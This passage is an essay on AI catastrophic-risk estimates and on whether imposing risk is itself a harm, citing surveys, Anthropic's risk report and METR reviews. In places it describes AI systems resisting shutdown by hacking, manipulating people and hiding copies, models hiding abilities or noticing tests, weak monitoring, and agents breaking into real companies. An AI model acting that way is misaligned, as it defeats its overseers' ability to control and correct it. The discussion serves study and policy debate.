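A reader who commented on the 2024 essay asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably make things worse. That is also a prediction about something without precedent. The reader was happy with policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A government that checks its policies only against the low end of the range of risk estimates is acting as if it knew the low end was right.

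Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this in a footnote, where they set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low because they think the people who want to restrict freedom have to justify their numbers. That is a sensible default for most products. But a company that exposes everyone to a danger is also imposing something on other people, so one could ask it for a justification too. The managers who launched Challenger put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to wait. Which side should carry that burden is a moral question that better forecasts wouldn't answer.

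It's also unclear whether dropping the numbers would help. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. "Meaningful" could stand for 1% or 30%, and numbers would at least make a disagreement of that size visible. But people interpret numbers differently too. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

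Another reader's comment strengthens the skeptics' case. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody intervenes, and climate scientists can estimate warming if nobody tries to prevent it. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable as part of ordinary business. When someone gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, it's often unclear how much caution they are assuming.

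Estimates from people inside the industry also vary widely. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists several. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These are answers to three different questions, so they may conflict less than they seem to. Different questions can't explain the spread in the tournament, though, where everyone was estimating the risk of extinction by 2100.

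### Popular arguments that the danger isn't real

Many skeptics rely on simpler arguments that don't involve probabilities. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed three of them from the press and found all three inadequate. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.) One argument is that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, and the other two are about the danger itself.

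According to the argument from human frailty, AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, malice or a tendency to believe hype. Its proponents conclude that, because we already have good reasons to correct those failings, we needn't spend much on studying AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues answer that several groups of researchers could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. If that counts as a human failing too, then so does every technological disaster, and the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Working out which failings matter most may also require studying the extreme scenarios.

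The other argument is that people will have plenty of chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent doomsday computer was "don't build one". Other critics point out that AI depends on people for electricity and chips, and that people could turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that developers would recognize a dangerous model before building it, or that rivals would agree to hold back. No leading AI lab joined the pause that the 2023 letter called for. Swoboda and colleagues also think that a superintelligence, once built, could resist being stopped by hacking to gain resources, manipulating people and hiding copies of itself.

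Swoboda and colleagues' reply about the early chances to stop is better than their reply about the later ones because it draws on how companies have behaved. The reply about the later ones assumes a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything and infers that it would win, which is the kind of untested causal story Narayanan and Kapoor object to. Swoboda and colleagues also leave the complaint about unreliable probabilities unanswered. They give good reasons not to be reassured by Pinker's advice, but showing that his argument for safety is bad doesn't provide evidence of danger.

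### What surveys of researchers measure

In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one of several questions about catastrophe, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this question, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very large figures.

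Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about the survey that reported, in varying words, a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The researchers surveyed had answered a broader question, which also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power.

The answers also depend on who responds. Grace and colleagues took steps to reduce and measure participation bias, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that critics still considered non-response a serious problem. Such effects can be large. Before an event at Harvard University, the organizers asked their audience an adapted version of the same question, and the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure. People who go to a talk on AI and extinction are not typical, although the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between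 the surveys.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is framed, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the differences are substantial. It also notes that the median researcher surveyed in 2022 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2060. In a survey a year later, the date was 2047. The researchers may have had good reasons to change their minds, but a forecast that moves by 13 years in one year is less stable than an insurer's accident rate.

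When researchers describe their worries in their own words, extinction is less prominent. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted thousands of written answers by hand and found that most concerns were more immediate and social. This doesn't contradict Grace and colleagues, because someone can worry mainly about misinformation and still think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe.

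More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which over half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. They could want that for many reasons, so the result is only indirect evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more skeptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. One might expect the company researchers to be more skeptical if doubt about extreme scenarios were mainly an excuse for people who profit from AI. The company researchers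 may know more about what is coming or may believe their employers' predictions too readily, and 25 interviews aren't enough to tell which.

These surveys make it hard to use "speculative" to mean that only cranks worry about catastrophe. But the median of 5% summarizes 1,321 guesses and does not measure the risk itself.

### What outsiders can check

Tests of particular models are better evidence than general opinions, at least about those models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), a long assessment of the company's own systems, claims that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model has harmful aims its developers don't know about, is very unlikely. The report also lists ways Anthropic could be wrong. Its models might hide their abilities better, or notice more often that they are being tested, than Anthropic believes, and dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow.

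METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that part of the assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

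The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

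Someone who said in July 2026 that Anthropic's current models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe therefore had the support of an informed outside group. That reassurance won't last, because it depends on what the models couldn't yet do, and Anthropic and its rivals are working to make their models more capable. Anyone who cites these reviews to defend a much stronger model will repeat the shuttle managers' mistake.

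More evidence comes from the 2026 break-ins by AI agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes those by its own models, and *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) also discusses the break-ins. The incidents show that agents can do real damage that nobody intended and that companies' precautions can fail, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI would try to seize control. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so a model that broke into a real company may have thought it was completing an exercise.

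Such incidents make catastrophe easier to imagine, but researchers can't yet use them to estimate its probability. They could estimate the rate of catastrophic failures if they knew how often minor ones occur and how the rate falls as failures get worse. Scientists can use small asteroids this way because an asteroid's size largely determines the damage it does. Nobody has found a similar measure that connects a break-in at a software company to the loss of human control.

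### Telling a report from a denial

"Speculative" is often an accurate word for the evidence, so it can be hard to tell when someone is also using it as an excuse. Neutralization theory suggests four questions to ask about a speaker, though no published study has tested them on statements about AI.

One test is whether a person who calls AI harms speculative applies the same standard of proof to AI's benefits. Kapoor and colleagues note that many AI executives predict a century's worth of progress in the next few years. As with AI catastrophe, there is no reference class of similar past events for judging how likely that is. An executive who dismisses catastrophe as speculative but asks investors to count on such predictions is applying the standard selectively. Kapoor and colleagues are more consistent. They also doubt that superintelligence would rapidly cure most diseases, because clinical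 trials take years. But programmers already use AI to write software, so it is consistent to trust that benefit more than a forecast of extinction.

It also helps to ask what would change the speaker's mind, preferably before the evidence arrives. Kapoor and colleagues again do well, because they plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research, and a future result could count against them. The 2024 essay does worse. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that there is little evidence that could change anyone's beliefs about the risk either way, and if so, little could change theirs. The question is just as awkward for people who are sure of disaster. Many of the forecasters in the 2022 tournament hardly changed their views after months of argument.

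Someone who honestly thinks the risk is unknown should usually want to find out more. A company that calls the danger unknown while keeping outside evaluators away is benefiting from its own ignorance. By this standard, Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR in, and less for keeping a veto over the October review. But support for research is easy to fake, because calling for more study can delay a decision forever. The smokers who wanted real proof about lung cancer could have kept asking for it for decades. We should therefore also ask what the speaker would do in the meantime, and which result would make them stop. Some research is itself dangerous, such as building a more powerful model to see whether it can be controlled.

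The most revealing sign that "speculative" is being used unfairly may be a shift from calling a risk unknown to calling it negligible. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". A claim can be speculative without being unlikely, so the second judgment needs its own support. Mitchell also gave a reason, which was that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. That reason is open to dispute, but unlike the bare assertion that nobody can know, it is an argument that the risk is low.

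People with no wish to excuse themselves can still fail these tests by reasoning badly, and a clever cynic could learn to pass them all.

### A chance somewhere between 0.1% and 20%

Suppose a company is about to release a new model, and everyone agrees that the chance of it causing a catastrophe is between 0.1% and 20%, but nobody can narrow the range. The figures are invented, though they aren't much wider than the spread among the tournament's AI experts. The top of the range is 200 times the bottom, so an engineer who calls any single estimate speculative is right. If she then calls the risk negligible, she contradicts herself, because she is claiming to know that the upper part of the range is wrong. A colleague who warns of a 20% chance makes the opposite mistake. They all agree that the chance is at least one in a thousand, so that minimum isn't speculative.

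A real skeptic might not accept the 0.1% figure, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly ask where it came from. But the skeptic would still need some reason to think the chance is lower, and the fact that nobody knows the chance doesn't provide one.

To get a single number from the range, the engineer has to assume how likely each value is. If she treats every value as equally likely, the average is about 10%. She might instead assume that each doubling is equally likely, so that the chance is as likely to be between 0.1% and 0.2% as between 10% and 20%. Then the average falls to 3.8%, and the median is 1.4%. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the second assumption cuts the average by more than half. This illustrates why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such numbers.

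Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, objects instead that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, because a few high values pull the average up. Under the engineer's second assumption, there is a 68% chance that the true figure is below the average of 3.8%. Bates is right that the average poorly describes the world we probably live in, but it is still the figure we would need for a bet, because it weights each possibility by how likely we think it is. Someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% should expect one about 10% of the time, even though neither possibility is 10%.

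She may not need a single number. If a month of outside testing is worth the cost whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 0.05%, the company should pay for it, because the whole range is above that threshold. If canceling the model is worthwhile only above 30%, nothing in the range justifies canceling it. The uncertainty matters for a year's delay that is worthwhile only above 5%, because 5% falls within the range. That gives the company another reason to do the testing, which might narrow the range. How to set such thresholds is a separate problem, but calling the evidence speculative doesn't make all three decisions equally doubtful. And if the company treats the danger as zero while telling investors to count on an equally uncertain cure for cancer, lack of evidence is not a good explanation for what it says.

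Now suppose the company releases this model and four more, and nothing goes wrong. In the simple case, the chance of harm per release is either 0.1% or 20%, with even odds. Five safe releases in a row would happen 99.5% of the time if the chance were 0.1%, but only 33% of the time if it were 20%. The engineer should now think there is about a 25% chance that the higher figure is right. Her overall estimate for the next release drops from 10% to 5%, so "nothing has happened yet" is real evidence. It would take about 24 safe releases to bring the estimate below 0.2%, assuming every model is equally dangerous. Companies try to make each new model more capable, so earlier safe releases are weaker evidence about the next one than this calculation assumes.

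## Whether imposing a risk is itself a harm

Some philosophers think that exposing people to a risk harms them, even if the danger passes and they never hear of it. If so, releasing a dangerous AI model immediately injures everyone it puts at risk, and a denial of injury is false however well things turn out. A company that has released five models without a disaster can truthfully say that none of them killed anyone, but it may be wrong to say that nobody was hurt.

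Legal philosophers have argued about whether imposing a risk is a harm since at least the 1990s, mostly with examples about guns, traps and drunk drivers. Rowe notes that many people think the victim of a wrong deserves compensation only if the wrong also harmed them, so far more acts would call for compensation if imposing a risk counted as harm. The answer also affects what the law may prohibit, because John Stuart Mill thought that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. If Beth drives drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian, she does no damage, yet almost everyone wants the police to stop drivers like her. Mill's rule would easily cover her if the risk harmed Adam. Otherwise we have to extend the rule to acts that are only likely to do harm.

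### Two definitions of harm

The philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to a legitimate interest, where an interest is something a person has a stake in. He distinguished two kinds of interest. Welfare interests, such as health and freedom from coercion, are things people need for almost any kind of life, while ulterior interests are personal goals, such as raising a family or becoming famous. People who think risk is a harm usually say it sets back a welfare interest.

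The other common definition is comparative. An event harms someone if it leaves them worse off, all things considered, than they would have been without it. Philosophers disagree about the right comparison. *Harm and risks of harm* (2022), a doctoral thesis from the University of Cambridge, compares a person's situation with how things were before. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a version in which the event must cause the person to be worse off. The choice matters most when the damage would have happened anyway. If one gunman shoots a man whom another was about to shoot, the victim is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, but much worse off than he was a minute earlier.

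Feinberg's definition and the comparative one can also lead to different conclusions. Suppose a friend breaks a promise to drive you to the airport, and the plane you miss crashes. You are far better off, so on the comparative definition your friend didn't harm you. Feinberg would say the broken promise still set back your interest in deciding part of your own future, and he counted that as a harm of a kind even when the person ends up better off.

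On either definition, someone who says that Beth harmed Adam has to explain what he lost, since his body, his belongings and his mood are just as they would have been if she had taken a taxi. On the comparative definition, Beth harmed him only if being safe is itself part of how well his life goes. On Feinberg's, she harmed him only if he has an interest in not being at risk, in addition to his interest in not being hit by a car.

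### Thwarted preferences

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, answers that Adam lost something he wanted. Other things being equal, people prefer to have a chance of a benefit and to avoid a risk of harm, and we are worse off when we don't get what we prefer. Adam would prefer that no drunk driver came near him, so Beth frustrates that preference and lowers what Finkelstein calls his "baseline welfare", whether or not he notices.

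One objection is that people can prefer almost anything, even danger, so a danger wouldn't harm a thrill-seeker who liked it. Finkelstein could accept that, since on her view a risk harms the people who don't want it. A harder problem is that our preferences often rest on mistakes. Someone with an undiagnosed cherry allergy may badly want a slice of cherry pie, but it seems wrong to say the pie would be good for her. Counting only the preferences of a fully informed person might solve this, but a fully informed Adam would know that Beth was going to miss him, so he would have nothing to object to. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek, who thinks risk is a harm for a different reason, says that "risk just disappears" from this all-knowing standpoint.

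In *But You Could Have Hurt Me!*, Bowen offers a solution to this problem before raising a worse one. Suppose the allergy causes a reaction only half the time. The woman can know that when she decides whether to eat the pie, without knowing whether this slice will cause one. Similarly, Adam could know everything relevant about Beth's drinking and driving without knowing how the drive ends. With that information, he would still object to the risk, so this problem doesn't defeat Finkelstein's argument.

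The worse problem is that we usually want to avoid risk only because we want to avoid harm. Bowen borrows the example of Dan, who wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. It snows, but he never goes skiing, so getting the snow he wanted does him no good. Counting such derivative desires also leads to silly results. If I want an apple that hangs within reach, I pick it. If it hangs higher, I also want a ladder. If I find one nearby and pick the apple, I have satisfied two desires instead of one, but my life has gone no better than if the apple had been within reach.

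Adam's desire to be free of risk looks like Dan's desire for snow. Adam wants to be safe so that nothing hits him, and nothing did. To test whether anyone wants safety for its own sake, Bowen imagines a person who wouldn't mind suffering a particular harm, because she would be fully compensated for it, but who still minds being at risk of it. Her attitude is baffling once we set aside anxiety and any dislike of gambling.

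Bowen allows that a few people may want to avoid risk for its own sake, in which case a risk might harm them. But that would be a strange basis for objecting to risk in general. In Bowen's main example, a woman plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate, pulling the trigger once without the gun firing. Her act is just as serious if the housemate, like most of us, wants to avoid risk only because she doesn't want to die.

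Finkelstein's approach still has defenders. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, acknowledges that the approach is "widely unpopular" and that the dominant view is that exposure to risk is not a harm. Zhou nevertheless tries to revive the approach, defending it against the objection that no such harm exists and against objections to its implications. The Cambridge thesis likewise concludes that, on a desire-based account of wellbeing, exposure to an unwanted risk is itself a harm. Someone who thinks wellbeing consists of pleasure has no reason to accept this conclusion, because a pure risk takes away no pleasure. Even on a desire-based account, the conclusion requires counting a desire that seems valuable only as a means. Maheshwari also rejects the preference account.

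### Unsafe options

In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012) and later work, Oberdiek argues that risk takes away options rather than frustrating desires. He draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an autonomous person needs enough acceptable options to choose from. If Beth sets a trap on a path, Adam can no longer walk there safely. He has lost an option even if he never goes that way and never learns about the trap. Oberdiek thinks other risks work similarly. If a bullet passes just to the left of your head, stepping that way would have killed you, so for that moment you weren't free to move safely.

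The comparison with a trap is appealing because we can lose options without knowing it. In Bowen's example, someone chooses between two doors, unaware that somebody has locked one of them. They take the open one and never find out. It isn't absurd to say that they had less choice than they thought.

It is much less clear that a passing danger reduces a person's autonomy by removing options. In an example from a review in the online law journal Jotwell, a man aims a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at a diner who doesn't know he is there, and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire. The diner's options "return to where they were", and it is hard to say what happened to her autonomy. A second commentator on the same page compares a gun that will kill a person in a chair only if she sits still with a contraption that will kill her only if she moves. Oberdiek's reasoning implies that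 the contraption is the graver threat, because it removes every option except sitting still, while the gun removes only that one. But the gun is obviously worse if she plans to stay in the chair.

Oberdiek's account also has trouble with people who aren't choosing anything. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, imagines somebody shooting at a person in a coma and missing. The person had no options to lose, but the shot is no less objectionable. Bowen makes the same point about babies and the sleeping housemate. A risk to all of humanity falls on infants and unconscious people as much as on anyone else, so an account that covered only people able to make plans would leave out many of those at risk.

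### Insults to dignity

Placani thinks Oberdiek describes the wrong loss. Someone who survives a murder attempt is upset mainly because somebody tried to kill her, not because she couldn't have stepped to the left. Placani argues that people have an interest in dignity, meaning in being treated as moral equals, and that deliberately targeting someone damages that interest whether or not the attack succeeds.

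This also answers the charge that it is circular to call a risk a harm when a risk is itself a chance of harm. Placani replies that the two harms are different. The insult of being a target happens at once, while the injury may never happen. She compares the insult to a seed from which the injury may grow.

However, the insult doesn't seem to depend on the risk. Rowe points out that a person who pulls the trigger of a gun she wrongly believes to be loaded treats her target with the same contempt as she would if it were loaded. The victim's dignity suffers equally in both cases, although only one involves any danger. If there is a harm here, it comes from the attempt. Bowen adds that Placani has the explanation backwards, because it is disrespectful to endanger people only if we already owe it to them not to. It is also odd that a tree could harm me by falling on me, but the risk of its falling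 could harm me only if a person created that risk.

Placani's argument covers only risks that someone imposes intentionally, without consent, in order to cause harm. She says that reckless and negligent acts can also damage dignity, but doesn't try to work out which ones do. Her argument as it stands therefore applies much better to a would-be murderer than to Beth, who hopes not to hit anybody.

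### The blank cartridge and the bingo machine

Rowe's own objection, which he calls the interference objection, is meant to apply to every version of the view. He argues that a risk would have to interfere with someone's interests to set them back, and that a risk in itself can't do that. He illustrates this with two cases, one for each of the main meanings of probability.

In one sense, a probability is a person's degree of confidence that something will happen. In a case Rowe calls Russian Roulette Aggressor, Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam, who hasn't noticed her, and pulls the trigger, intending to kill him. She believes she has loaded one bullet and left five chambers empty, so she thinks she has a one-in-six chance of killing him. In fact, the cartridge is a blank, which wouldn't have hurt Adam even if it had gone off. Beth's act is plainly wrong, but the one-in-six risk existed only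 in her mind, and Rowe concludes that it couldn't have set back Adam's interests.

In *What's Wrong with Risk?*, Parr and Slavny (2019) also deny that pure risks are harms and observe that many such risks exist only in the mind of the person taking them. Oberdiek could reply that he judges risks by the evidence a reasonable person would have, not by what the risk-taker happens to believe. But Beth's mistake about the cartridge was reasonable, and a reasonable mistake about a blank doesn't make a bench dangerous in the way that a trap's material and position make a path dangerous.

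Probability can also be a fact about the world, independent of what anyone believes. Rowe illustrates this sense with a case called Deadly Bingo. Beth has a lottery machine with twenty balls, connected to a loaded gun that points at Adam. If ball number 13 comes out, the gun fires. Adam is in real danger, and Rowe asks when that danger starts to harm him.

The risk can't harm Adam when Beth sets up the machine, because nothing can happen until she turns it on. It also can't harm him when ball 13 drops, because by then the draw is over and he is being shot, not put at risk. The only plausible time is while the balls are tumbling. To test this, Rowe adds a perfect predictor, who knows every prior cause and can tell that ball 13 won't come out. Rowe thinks that a guardian of Adam's interests who heard this prediction wouldn't pay anything to have the machine switched off, because it is no more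 dangerous to Adam than an empty gun. If the tumbling balls harmed him, the guardian should be willing to pay at least something.

One might object that no real guardian could have such a prediction. Rowe replies that the risk would then come from our ignorance, so it would again be the kind of probability that exists only in people's minds.

### Chance and the best-informed judge

In his 2024 reply to Rowe, *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson grants that Rowe's objections work in a deterministic world if risk means somebody's confidence that harm will occur or a relative frequency. In such a world, the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. A relative frequency is the share of similar cases that end badly, such as the share of people with Beth's symptoms who have a heart attack. It describes a group, so it isn't obvious how it could be good or bad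 for one member. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argued on related grounds that imposing risk in this sense should be neither a crime nor a civil wrong, at least if those require harm.

Stefánsson instead suggests that the chance of an event is how confident an ideal reasoner would be that it will happen if they knew as much about the relevant facts as it is possible to know. The facts determine this number whether or not such a reasoner exists, much as they determine the temperature. A hot day can make it unsafe for Beth to go running even if she hasn't looked at a thermometer, and Stefánsson thinks a chance can set back her interest in safety in the same way. In his example, Beth has a heart condition that severe stress would make fatal. She never suffers such stress or learns about the condition, but on his view she is still in real danger, and this is bad for her.

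He can then answer Rowe's question about timing. Beth starts to harm Adam when she presses the button, because that is when the chance of a shooting rises above zero. If the predictor really can know that ball 13 won't come out, the best-informed judge would know it too, so the chance is zero and Adam was never at risk. Rowe's guardian is right not to pay, but we can no longer learn anything about risk from the case.

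That answer is clever, but if the world is deterministic, it could mean that a pure risk never harms anyone. Which ball will come out is then already settled when Beth presses the button. If all the facts that settle it can be known, the best-informed judge is certain of the result, and every chance is either zero or 100%. Any risk that came to nothing had a chance of zero all along, so there would be no pure risks to cause harm.

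Stefánsson says his view holds whether or not the world is deterministic. To keep pure risks in a deterministic world, he needs some facts that even the best possible judge couldn't know. Such facts may well exist, since perhaps nobody could ever measure twenty tumbling balls precisely enough. But then the size of Adam's injury depends on the limits of possible knowledge, whereas temperature doesn't depend on how good a thermometer could be. If we set those limits by the best existing instruments, a better camera in a laboratory would reduce the harm to Adam without changing the machine, the gun or the bench. If we set them by what the laws of nature allow, we would have to settle a difficult question in physics to know whether Beth harmed him. The reply works best if the world contains truly random events, which no judge could foresee, and Stefánsson notes that Rowe's predictor may make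 little sense in such a world.

Stefánsson also does not answer Bowen's point about derivative desires. Even if a chance is as real as the temperature, that doesn't explain why it is bad for someone it never hurts. A hot day is bad for a runner because she might collapse or because she has to stay at home. If she had no plans to run and felt fine, the heat did her no harm. Stefánsson shows that a risk can be a fact about the world, but he mostly assumes that this fact matters to people apart from what it might lead to.

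### Adding the risk to the outcome

Bowen also raises an objection that applies whatever the reason for calling risk a harm. Suppose someone exposes one person to a 50% chance of an electric shock and another to a 25% chance of the same shock, and both get it. Most of us would say they suffered equally. But if risk is a harm, and a bigger risk is a bigger harm, then the first person suffered more.

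Suppose the shock is a harm of 100 units, and the harm of a risk is the probability of the threatened harm times its size. The first person then suffers 50 units from the risk and 100 from the shock, for a total of 150. The second suffers 25 and 100, for a total of 125. The difference seems even stranger if the cause is lightning, since nobody thinks that a bolt does more harm to a person who was more likely to be struck.

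Finkelstein anticipated the problem and suggested that when the outcome occurs, its harm includes the harm of the risk. Each person then suffers a total harm of 100. But the first person had already suffered 50 before the shock, so the shock added only 50 for her, while it added 75 for the second person. Bowen finds it implausible that the same shock does less harm to somebody because she was in more danger beforehand.

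Bond prices behave in the same way, which makes that result less strange. If a bond that pays 100 suddenly has a 50% chance of paying nothing, its price falls to about 50, and the owner loses only the other 50 if the borrower defaults. A bond with a 25% chance of default falls to about 75 and has 75 left to lose. Nobody counts the early fall again at default, so Finkelstein's accounting is coherent. However, the bond's owner loses money early because buyers know about the danger and offer less. With a pure risk, nobody knows about the danger, and Adam couldn't have sold his position on the bench anyway. The comparison therefore supports calling a known risk a loss, but it gives little support for saying the same of the risks the philosophers are arguing about.

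On balance, the arguments favor Rowe, Bowen and Maheshwari. Pure risk is probably not a harm, or it is one only for people with unusual desires or in a world with the right kind of randomness. As all three accept, it can still be wrong to endanger people without harming them, though Rowe adds that risky acts are somewhat less objectionable than they would be if the risk were itself a harm.

### Whether a risky AI release harms anyone

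Nobody appears to have applied this debate to AI developers, so its implications for them have to be inferred. Those implications depend heavily on what we are uncertain about.

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers that largely determine how it would behave in a given situation, including whether it would resist being shut down. Its developers may not know how it would behave, because their tests are imperfect and they can't yet reliably read a model's aims from the numbers. When they say there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, they are mostly describing their own ignorance. They are like a person who has a gun but can't tell whether the cartridge is live.

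Suppose the model is harmless. The 10%, like Beth's one in six, was then a reasonable belief about a danger that didn't exist. Rowe would say the release harmed nobody. Stefánsson would probably have to agree, because his best-informed judge would know the model was harmless, unless it is impossible even in principle to find that out from the numbers.

The model might instead be dangerous but never do anything terrible, perhaps because it never gets an opportunity. This case is closer to the bingo machine, because the model could have caused a catastrophe, and on Stefánsson's view it may have harmed everyone in the meantime. So even if he is right, whether a release hurts people depends on whether the model is dangerous, which is what skeptics and worriers disagree about. Calling risk a harm doesn't make up for the lack of evidence, because a critic can't refute "nobody has been hurt" with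 a probability that might reflect only what we don't know.

The same reasoning weakens the company's claim. Take the earlier example, in which the chance of catastrophe per release was equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, and suppose that these are chances in Stefánsson's sense. The engineer's best estimate was about 10%, but the chance people actually face is either 0.1% or 20%. If risk is a harm, the injury is 200 times as large in the second case as in the first. A company that accepted Stefánsson's view could honestly say that it didn't know how badly it had hurt people, but not that it had hurt no one.

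Other uncertainties about AI are less about what a model is like. A company might know from testing that its model can help people design a dangerous virus, but not know whether anyone who wants to do that will get access to the model. The model's ability is then like the loaded gun, and the arrival of a malicious user is like the draw of the ball. Here the interference objection is easier to resist, because the danger isn't just in the developer's mind. The same might be true of a decision to start training, if nobody could know beforehand what kind of model would result. But a defender of the view would still have to answer Bowen.

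The arguments for calling risk a harm also apply unevenly to AI. On Finkelstein's account, releasing an AI system harms only people who don't want the risk, and some people do accept it, such as a patient with an incurable disease who might gladly take a small chance of catastrophe in exchange for faster medical research. Oberdiek's account also fits awkwardly, because a trap closes one path and leaves the others open, while a threat to everyone makes every option a little more dangerous and leaves nothing safer to choose. One could say that people have lost all their safe options, or that their choices are the same as before. Placani's argument barely applies, since AI developers generally aren't trying to hurt anyone. If their conduct insults people's dignity, it does so through recklessness, a case she leaves to others.

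A developer who says "nobody has been hurt" about a risky release that turned out safely is therefore probably right, as Beth is the morning after her drive, but the release may still have been wrong.

### Fear and disruption

Known risks, by contrast, can hurt people well before any catastrophe. In Bowen's roulette example, the sleeping housemate might learn the next morning what happened. She could be terrified, buy a lock for her door, stay with friends or move out. Those are ordinary harms on either definition, but they come from learning about the risk, which was over before she woke up.

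Maheshwari argues that a risk can plausibly harm people only through its bad effects, such as distress, and that this happens only in a narrow range of cases. Many risks go unnoticed by the people they threaten.

Catastrophic AI risk gets a lot of publicity, so for many people it is no longer a pure risk in the stricter sense. Hoes and Gilardi found that even a few headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about it. Concern in a survey isn't the same as suffering, but some people may lose sleep, give up a career or decide not to have children because they expect the worst. Those harms would happen now, even if no AI system ever kills anyone, and someone who calls all the harm from AI catastrophe hypothetical overlooks them.

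Fear is still a poor measure of what is wrong with a dangerous release, because it depends on what people believe. Alarming press coverage could make millions of people afraid of a harmless model. And if fear were the only injury, a company with a dangerous model could avoid harming people by keeping the model secret, since nobody would be frightened.

Treating fear as the injury also changes who seems to have caused it. When Vance said that Americans shouldn't be scared, the people who had scared them were the ones giving the warnings. A neighbor who told the housemate about the gun would also distress her, but the housemate would be right to be angry at the woman who pulled the trigger. If the neighbor had made the story up, the housemate would be just as distressed, and the neighbor would be to blame.

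## Whether a risk can wrong people it does not harm

Almost everyone thinks that a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate does something terrible, and does it to her housemate in particular, even if the gun does not fire and she harms nobody. A developer who says "nobody has been hurt" usually wants listeners to conclude that nobody did anything wrong, and this example counts against that inference.

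The last part is relevant to denial of the victim. People can act wrongly without wronging anyone, perhaps by smashing a rare fossil that nobody owns. But if the woman wronged her housemate, a risky act can have a victim without causing an injury. A company that released a dangerous AI model might then owe everyone an apology even if nothing went wrong.

### A right not to be put at risk

Judith Jarvis Thomson examined the idea that people have a right not to be put at risk, and David McCarthy defended it. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, explains its appeal with a case in which someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person for fun and the gun doesn't fire. No amount of fun could justify pulling the trigger. The sleeper or a bystander could justifiably use force to prevent it, and the state could punish the shooter, perhaps severely. These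 are typical signs that someone has infringed a right, and it can't be the right not to be harmed, because the shooter harmed nobody.

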